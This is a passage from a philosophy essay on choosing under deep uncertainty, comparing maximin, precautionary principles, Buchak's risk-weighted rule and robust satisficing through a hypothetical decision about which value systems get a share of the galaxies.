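If there's no limit to how bad a future can be, every option could lead to one too terrible to accept. Whether any option has an acceptable worst outcome then depends on Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic.

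One way to apply Gardiner's requirement is to ask for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by David Resnik, who judges plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and coherence with what people already know. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. This lets the chooser apply the requirement without the probabilities they are supposed to lack, but it might also admit too many threats.

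Others think the separation is impossible. If people have enough evidence to call a threat realistic, they have enough to give it at least a rough probability, even if the range is as wide as 1% to 18%. On this view, Rawls's condition must require that probabilities be unclear rather than absent. This seems the better account, but it weakens the case for maximin, because anyone who calls a group's cruelty realistic can then estimate roughly how likely it is, and a rough range is sometimes enough to make maximin unnecessary.

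Carter and Peterson raised a puzzle about unreliable evidence. Suppose a scholar who has studied a movement's scriptures puts the chance that it will create suffering servants at 20%, and others give the scholar's method a 50% chance of being sound. Multiplying the two gives 10%, so weaker evidence makes the danger look smaller and precaution harder to justify. Carter and Peterson thought weaker evidence should make precaution easier to justify, because it means that things might turn out worse than expected.

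One reply is that people should multiply as long as they hold the outcome fixed at the worst they consider realistic, because then they have no worse outcome to consider. But multiplying also ignores the chance of that outcome if the method is unsound. If this chance is 6%, the overall probability is 13%, below the scholar's estimate. If it is 30%, the overall probability is 25%, above the estimate. Unreliable evidence can therefore make precaution more or less urgent, depending on what people would believe without it.

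Some defenders of precaution hold that the worse an outcome would be, the less evidence people need before they act. To avoid paranoia, these defenders apply the rule only to threats that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. There is no credible scientific basis for conspiracy theorists' fear that 5G mobile networks will ruin people's health, so the size of the imagined harm is irrelevant. The same safeguard protects unpopular groups. A rumour that the shrine-builders secretly plan to torture billions of people doesn't become credible just because the torture would be terrible.

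### Judging inclusion and exclusion by the same standard

A minimum standard doesn't determine what to do if the precaution could realistically cause harm too. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the principle would then recommend both for and against the same measure. His consistency test forbids justifying a precaution by a version of the principle that would also rule it out. The rule "Exclude any group that might do grave harm" fails this test if a chance of grave harm is enough to forbid an action, because excluding the reformers might also do grave harm.

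Steel considers two ways to avoid this result. One is to say that a precaution is always against a particular danger. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics before surgery, for example, are guarding against infection, not against the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that this is no reason to disregard resistance when deciding how to prescribe. Likewise, people who think of exclusion as a precaution against cruelty still have to consider what else it could do.

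The other way is to argue that the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel answers that regulating is an action by the government, so any harm it causes falls under the stronger duty. Permanently denying a group a share is also an action, and those who do it are at least partly responsible if it leaves a terrible practice in place.

If people judge both options by the same standard, some fears about each are realistic. It's realistic to fear a group whose doctrine calls for cruelty or which has a record of mistreating those in its power. A fear isn't realistic just because the group might turn cruel within the next billion years, since the same is true of whoever would get the galaxies instead.

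The fear of excluding a group is realistic if the group can point to an actual or planned practice, identify the victims and give good reasons to think they will suffer. The reformers can do all of this, but a sect that objects to the colour of other people's planets can't identify a victim. A group can't meet this standard just by citing Williams's argument that our society is probably committing some unrecognised wrong, since the argument gives no reason to think that any particular group has found that wrong.

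Factory farming gives us reason to think that wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion could both be terrible. It shows how much harm indifference to suffering can do, but ordinary people buy the meat, and those who object are a minority that the majority might one day exclude.

The contrast Rawls needed therefore exists for only some value systems. If a sect openly praises torture and has no credible complaint about what anyone else is doing, only exclusion is safe. With the reformers, both options are dangerous. With the shrine-builders, neither option threatens anyone with extreme suffering, and the worst realistic outcome is losing whatever good their shrines or other people's projects would have done.

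The answer can also depend on how many decisions people judge at once. Vredenburgh, writing about AI, observes that releasing one slightly more advanced system may add too little risk to call for precaution, although all such releases together add a great deal. Suppose people ignore any chance of disaster below 1%, and each of 200 disputed value systems has a 0.5% chance of using its share cruelly. Including any one of them counts as safe, but if all 200 are included and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one uses its share cruelly. Excluding all 200 is just as dangerous if each has a 0.5% chance of being right about some grave wrong.

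Vredenburgh finds nothing in the precautionary principle that determines how many choices to consider together. A permanent division of the galaxies would settle all the claims at about the same time, so it seems reasonable to judge them together. Judging them together makes it harder to find an arrangement with an acceptable worst outcome, whichever view people favor.

### A capped share and a ban on creating suffering

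People could also give a disputed group a limited share, on condition that it creates no suffering. Suppose a limited share for the reformers yields 0 if their system is abhorrent and 300 if it is right.

| | The system is abhorrent | The system is right | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclude** | 10 | −200 | −200 |
| **Include with a full share** | −100 | 1,000 | −100 |
| **Include with a capped share** | 0 | 300 | 0 |

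Maximin selects the capped share, and would do so even if wrongful exclusion were worth −50. In the base table it selects exclusion, because exclusion is worth 10 there in both columns. So a capped share is the cautious choice only when exclusion might go badly wrong.

Whether 0 is acceptable depends on what the future would be like. A total of 0 could describe an empty universe, or one in which great happiness balances great misery, and few people would find either acceptable. But if the ban works and the other groups go on living well, the true figure should be close to the 10 they would achieve alone, minus whatever the reformers waste. In that case, 0 is a pessimistic estimate of a future that most people could accept.

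All of this depends on whether someone can enforce the ban. Suppose the reformers' system is abhorrent and they ignore the ban but keep to three-tenths of a full share. If harm is proportional to resources, the result is −30. If they also seize the rest of a full share, it is −100.

| What people can enforce | Worst outcome of the capped share | Maximin's choice if wrongful exclusion is worth −50 | Maximin's choice if it is worth −200 |
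|---|---|---|---|
| **The cap and the ban** | 0 | Capped share | Capped share |
| **Only the cap** | −30 | Capped share | Capped share |
| **Neither** | −100 | Exclusion | Capped or full share |

Only the first row has an acceptable worst outcome. In the others, maximin again ranks disasters. Its ranking also doesn't depend on how likely enforcement is to fail. Suppose *p* is 5%, wrongful exclusion is worth −200, and failed enforcement is worth −100 if the system is abhorrent. The capped share then has a higher expected value than exclusion if the chance that enforcement works is above about 84%. Maximin favors the same option whether that chance is 99% or 1%, as long as failure is a realistic possibility.

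MacAskill and Assadi give reasons for both hope and doubt about enforcement. An advanced AI system assigned to uphold a constitution might do so indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and use the originals to check that its goals had not changed. But a group that already held a star system might be able to keep out a much stronger attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust and threaten to destroy the resources if anyone attacked. Enforcement is therefore much more credible if the enforcer settles each star system together with the group, since an enforcer that arrives later may never get in.

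An enforcer that never changed would also preserve any mistake in its instructions. Most people in the example see nothing wrong with wild nature, so a ban they wrote would probably prohibit the reformers' experiments and permit the parasites. A ban that covered wild animals and bound everyone would guard against both disasters, but people would agree to it only if they had already accepted the reformers' main point.

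Even a perfectly enforced cap leaves the condition on gains in doubt. If the reformers are right, a capped share yields 300 instead of 1,000, and the missing 700 doesn't count under maximin. Exclusion has the highest expected value when *p* is below about 2%, a capped share when it is between 2% and 12.5%, and a full share when it is higher. If *p* is 50%, choosing a capped share over a full one lowers expected value by 300 units. The loss would be small only for a system that a modest share nearly satisfies.

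### Review dates and delay

Unlike the parties in the original position, people dividing the galaxies might be able to revise their choice. MacAskill and Assadi suggest reauthorisation clauses, under which major international laws and treaties would lapse unless people renewed them, particularly those on space resources and the rights of digital beings.

Review dates could make either error much less harmful. Suppose the −100 from wrongful inclusion accumulates evenly over a billion years. If a review ended the harm after a thousand years, the total would be −0.0001. That is tiny on this scale, but a thousand years of misery across several galaxies could include more suffering than all of human history. Someone who thinks no gain can outweigh extreme suffering would still find that outcome unacceptable.

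Reviews also work only if the reviewers can find out what has happened and act on it. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so news from there would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least as long to get back. A group might also refuse to give up a star system that it could defend. Review dates are therefore much more useful for laws and treaties made before anyone leaves than for distant settlements.

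The effect of an expiry date also depends on which rule expires. If a grant of galaxies expires, the group loses its share unless the others agree to renew it, but if an exclusion expires, the group can claim a share unless the others agree to keep it out. If a ban on creating suffering expires because people fail to agree on renewing it, the potential victims lose their protection. A sensible treaty might therefore put an expiry date on the grants and exclusions but not on the ban.

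MacAskill and Assadi suggest a simpler option, an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. The delay might sacrifice very little. If each year of waiting put one galaxy in a billion out of reach, a thousand-year ban would lose about a millionth of the reachable galaxies, and the 1,000 in the table would fall to 999.999.

Delaying the decision could have large benefits. Suppose *p* is 5% and the delay reveals whether the reformers are right. People would then give them a full share if they are right, which yields 1,000, and exclude them otherwise, which yields 10. The expected value would be 59.5, compared with 15 for an enforceable capped share chosen now, and the worst outcome would be an acceptable 10. A delay probably wouldn't settle every moral question, but people could use the time to find out whether redesigned animals really suffer less and whether anyone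 can enforce a ban on cruelty.

But delay isn't automatically safe. Existing victims keep suffering while others deliberate, and a group that breaks the ban could take the best territory before the others react. Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a dictator secures power for only ten years, uses that time to gain another twenty, and then acquires AI that makes the regime permanent.

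If people kept extending the ban, everyone would in effect be excluded. Steel warns against using scientific uncertainty to justify continual delay, and the people who benefit from present arrangements can always find some uncertainty to cite. They would find it harder to keep postponing a decision if the ban were due to end once a method of enforcement had worked in a settlement near enough to inspect.

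## What to do when the conditions are only partly met

People who put off dividing the galaxies will still have to decide eventually, and Rawls's conditions will probably hold only in part. They may be sure that *p*, the chance that a disputed system is right, is below 50%, but not know how far below. The gain they would forgo may matter somewhat, but not a great deal. A rule that applies only when the conditions hold fully gives them no guidance.

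### How far one condition can make up for another

The threshold for *p* in the base table is *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is the possible loss and *G* is the possible gain. If people know only that *p* is at most 50%, exclusion is at least as good at every probability they consider possible once *L* is as large as *G*. That happens if the abhorrent outcome is worth −980 instead of −100, or if the good outcome is worth 120 instead of 1,000. A graver danger or a smaller gain can therefore make up for some knowledge of the probabilities, much as Rawls allowed in 2001. A graver danger can also make up for a larger gain, and a smaller gain for a milder danger, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*.

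Ignorance of *p* can't do the same for the other two conditions, because not knowing *p* gives no reason to care more about the loss than about the gain. An unacceptable minimum also makes the condition on gains harder to meet. If wrongful exclusion is worth −200, as it might be for the reformers who object to suffering in wild nature, then avoiding it is part of the gain from inclusion, and *G* rises from 990 to 1,200.

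Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that anyone who limits maximin to suitable cases faces a dilemma. If a case is suitable only when the outcomes short of disaster differ little, maximin applies to hardly any policy decision. If those outcomes can differ a lot, maximin ignores something people ought to consider.

A fixed cutoff also produces sudden reversals. Suppose people decide that a gain of up to 20 units "matters little", and use maximin below that line and expected value above it. They would exclude a system that is 99% likely to be right if the gain were 19 units, and include it if the gain were 21. A rule that becomes more or less cautious gradually would be better.

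### Two grounds for looking at the worst case

Buchak, a philosopher who works on decision theory, distinguishes two grounds for such caution in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

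Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance can lead to different choices when people learn more. Suppose *p* is somewhere between 5% and 30%, and two choosers exclude the system, the first out of ambiguity aversion and the second out of risk avoidance. New evidence then puts *p* at exactly 20%, where inclusion has an expected value of 120. The first chooser no longer has any objection to inclusion. The second may still refuse because there is still an 80% chance of disaster.

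Buchak thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation for both precautionary principles and Rawls's principle about inequalities, because it picks out the ethical facts that defenders of those principles should care about. The cosmic choice seems to support her view, since someone who fears galaxies full of suffering is worried about the suffering and would hardly be reassured to learn that its probability was precisely 80%.

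Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion also favour different kinds of project. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), Buchak compares three programmes that each add one unit of expected value. The first is almost certain to add about one unit. The second, like insurance, lowers the chance of an outcome worth −100 by one percentage point. The third, like a lottery ticket, raises the chance of an outcome worth 100 by the same amount. A risk-avoidant donor ranks the insurance first, the near-certain improvement second and the lottery ticket last. If the effects of the insurance and the lottery ticket are equally ambiguous, a donor who is ambiguity-averse but not risk-avoidant ranks the near-certain improvement first and is indifferent between the other two.

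Including a group that would use its share to end an existing cruelty is like buying insurance, while including one that promises an extravagant paradise is like buying a lottery ticket. Risk avoidance is therefore a reason to include the first group more readily, even if both offer the same expected value.

### The risk-weighted rule

We can calculate expected value by starting with an option's worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's rule keeps these steps but replaces each probability with a function of it, *r*. If the outcomes from worst to best are *x*(1), *x*(2) and so on up to *x*(*n*), and *P*(*i*) is the probability of getting at least *x*(*i*), the option is worth

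*x*(1) + the sum, for *i* from 2 to *n*, of *r*(*P*(*i*)) × (*x*(*i*) − *x*(*i* − 1)).

The function runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a 10% chance gets a weight of 1%.

Buchak illustrates the rule with a choice of career. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. Music school offers a 10% chance of success and law school a 99% chance, so their expected values are 1 and 0.99. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², music school is worth 0.1 and law school about 0.98. Law school would be better even if success as a musician were worth 90.

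In the base table, the worst outcome of inclusion is −100 and the possible improvement is 1,100, so inclusion is worth −100 + 1,100*r*(*p*). Exclusion is worth 10 for certain, so inclusion is better when *r*(*p*) is above 10%. The table below gives the value of *p* above which inclusion is better under each version of the rule, first with the original numbers and then with one outcome changed.

| Outcomes | *r* = *p* | *r* = *p*² | *r* = *p*^2.5 | *r* = *p*^10 |
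|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original base table** | 10% | 32% | 40% | 79% |
| **Good outcome worth a million** | 0.01% | 1% | 2.6% | 40% |
| **Abhorrent outcome worth 9** | 0.1% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 50% |
| **Abhorrent outcome worth −10,000** | 91% | 95% | 96% | 99% |

Maximin favours exclusion in every row. It is the limit of the risk-weighted rule as the exponent grows, where *r*(*p*) is 0 for every *p* below 1. With any finite exponent, the chooser still responds to the size of the gain and the loss, and requires much less assurance when only one unit is at risk.

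People can reasonably differ over how risk-avoidant to be, but Buchak thinks there are limits. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person might care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. That is close to *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, which gives the worse half 82% of the weight. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well. The function *p*^10 gives the worse half 99.9% of the weight, so it is also far outside her limit. Under her suggested limit, the most cautious reasonable threshold in the base table is about 40%.

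Buchak also argues that when we decide for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts don't work needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Since we can't ask future people, she concludes that climate policy should be very risk-avoidant. Nearly everyone affected by a division of the galaxies would be a future person, so her argument seems to favour the 40% threshold over the 10% one.

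The argument is harder to apply there, though. Buchak had in mind people in the next 200 years or so, and her principle rests on what those affected could reasonably complain about. Wrongful exclusion may leave nobody to complain, in which case the principle ignores the good that is lost. Someone who thinks that loss is large needs another reason to be as cautious as Buchak recommends.

Another objection is that the parties may not know the probabilities. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak applied her rule to the original position and concluded that the interests of the worse off should get more weight than those of the better off, but not all the weight. Weithman (2025) replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her argument requires the parties to know how many people would belong to each social class under each principle, which he thinks they couldn't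 know. People deciding about a value system likewise may not know *p*.

Choosers can still use the rule with a range of probabilities. Buchak suggests calculating an option's risk-weighted value at each probability, then giving some weight to the lowest result and the rest to the highest. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *p* is between 5% and 30%, inclusion is worth between about −97 and −1, so exclusion is better whatever the weights. If *p* is between 35% and 60%, inclusion is worth between about 35 and 296, so inclusion is better whatever the weights.

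The rule also works when no option is safe. If wrongful exclusion is worth −200, *p* is 1% and *r*(*p*) = *p*², exclusion is worth about 6 and inclusion about −100. The rule therefore selects exclusion, whereas maximin selects inclusion, which is nearly certain to end in disaster. Inclusion becomes the better choice when *p* reaches about 19%. This threshold is lower than the 32% in the base table because exclusion is now dangerous too.

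Risk avoidance can favour sharing as well. Buchak shows that a risk-avoidant donor may split a gift between two equally promising charities, unless they would succeed or fail together. Suppose exactly one of two linear value systems is right, and that system would create one unit of value with each per cent of the resources. If the favourite has a 51% chance of being right, giving it everything has an expected value of 51, and an even split guarantees 50. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², giving it everything is worth only about 26, and would beat the even split only if the favourite's chance of being right were above about 71%. A moderate dislike of risk therefore avoids the winner-takes-all result that expected value gives for linear systems, without requiring maximin.

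### Peterson's theorems and their premises

Peterson's 2006 case against the precautionary principle rests on two theorems. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* sets out the four premises of the more powerful one:

- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, the other is better, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
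- **The Archimedean condition.** Some non-negligible cut in the chance of catastrophe always balances a shift towards worse outcomes short of it.
- **Dominance.** If one option does at least as well as another in every circumstance, the other isn't better.
- **Ordering.** People can rank all the options consistently.

No rule can satisfy all four premises. The Archimedean premise allows two options to be equally good even though one is more likely to end in catastrophe, which the precaution premise forbids. Peterson concluded that we should give up the precaution premise.

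Boyer-Kassem raised two objections besides the one about incommensurable outcomes. First, Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, but precaution matters most when people may be unable to list them, as before anyone knew that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. Second, the precaution premise compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. Suppose one plan for repairing a leaking nuclear plant would kill the repair team in a single scenario with a 10% chance, while another would kill them in any of eight scenarios with a 5% chance each. Under Peterson's premise, the second plan is better, although it is four times as likely to kill the team. A value system could likewise do harm in many ways, none very likely.

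In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) answers the complaint about incommensurability by proving stronger versions of Peterson's theorems. Stewart assumes only that people can judge which available options are acceptable. The proofs don't use dominance, or require people to rank every pair of outcomes or compare the likelihood of every pair of events. As for unknown outcomes, Stewart doubts that precaution has any interesting application unless people can describe the outcomes at least roughly.

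The first of Stewart's theorems has two premises. Under the first premise, an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, and both are acceptable if they are equally likely to. The second requires people to choose the option that makes the less bad of two outcomes more likely, if the options are otherwise alike. Suppose two ways of sharing the galaxies, A and B, each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. A carries a 9% chance of misery in one galaxy and a 1% chance of misery in a thousand galaxies, and B reverses these chances. By the first premise both are acceptable, but by the second only A is.

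A defender of precaution can deny that equal chances of catastrophe make two options equally acceptable. Stewart concedes in a note that some advocates may want to do this. They give up little by doing so, because someone who fears misery in one galaxy can still think misery in a thousand is worse.

Stewart's second theorem keeps a version of Peterson's precaution premise but replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. The new condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options, the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. This directly contradicts the precaution premise, which rules out every such pair. Anyone who keeps the premise therefore has to hold that no benefit ever justifies a sufficiently large increase in the chance of catastrophe.

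Someone who defends maximin only under Rawls's conditions can reject the precaution premise instead. That premise covers choices between two options that might both end in catastrophe. Such choices don't meet Rawls's conditions, which require an option with an acceptable worst outcome, so someone who holds this view can accept trade-offs there. The theorem is a problem for people who think no gain can ever outweigh extreme suffering, if they apply that view even when every option carries a serious risk of such suffering.

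Under this defence, the conditional rule gives no guidance when no option is safe. Buchak's rule does apply to such cases, and she points out that it satisfies the principles Peterson relied on as long as *r* always rises with the probability. Every function in the table of thresholds meets that requirement, but maximin doesn't, because its *r* stays at 0 until the probability reaches 1.

Stewart also suggests a way to combine precaution with trade-offs. People would first discard any option that isn't best at some probability in their range, as Thornley proposed, and then compare the rest by their lowest expected values. The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. If *p* is between 15% and 30% in the base table, inclusion is better throughout that range, so Stewart's first step removes exclusion. Under the reverse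 order, people would exclude the system if they counted −100 as a catastrophe. Stewart's order seems more reasonable here, unless no gain can outweigh the harm.

### Options that do well enough

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as an alternative to looking for the best option. The decision-maker determines what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

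In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this idea as it appears in Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation for planning under deep uncertainty. One study used the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. The researchers ran a model under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for policies that never did much worse than the best alternative, instead of choosing a policy to suit one forecast.

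What robust satisficing recommends in the base table depends on the standard for "good enough".

| Standard | Exclusion meets it | Inclusion meets it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 10** | In both columns | If the system is right | Exclude |
| **At least 11** | In neither column | If the system is right | Include |
| **Within 200 of the better option** | If the system is abhorrent | In both columns | Include |
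| **Within 50 of the better option** | If the system is abhorrent | If the system is right | Undecided |

Raising the standard from 10 to 11 reverses the recommendation. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RAND work on how far an option may fall short of the best one, and they suppose that decision-makers must set the limit themselves. In the base table, settling for 10 means deciding that the other 990 units don't matter. Anyone who adopts that standard is assuming Rawls's condition on gains and still needs an argument that it holds.

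Another difficulty is how to count circumstances. In the last row of the table, each option does well enough in one column, and treating the columns as equally important looks much like giving each a 50% chance. If people instead count the probabilities at which an option does well enough, they need a way to measure how much of the range those probabilities cover. With a range of 5% to 30% and a standard of 11, inclusion does well enough over roughly four-fifths of the range, but only if every part counts equally.

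Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that such a measure needn't be a hidden probability. If the evidence supports only a range, no single number within it is correct, so the measure of part of the range isn't the chance that the correct number lies there. They think this reply fails when people count possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. The system in the base table is either right or abhorrent, so counting columns seems to reintroduce probabilities.

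They find a better argument for satisficing in voting theory. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two similar combined policies, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this result. We can treat each probability in a range as a voter. A chooser who picks the option that is best at the most probabilities might then exclude a value system because support for including it was split between a full share and a capped share. Picking the option that is good enough at the most probabilities makes that less likely.

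Supporters of robust satisficing can't point to a record of success over long periods, because the methods are recent and nobody has seen how such decisions turn out centuries later. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think the case for it has to rest mainly on whether its principles are convincing in themselves. To use it for dividing the galaxies, supporters would have to defend a particular standard of "good enough" to people who disagree about what is good.
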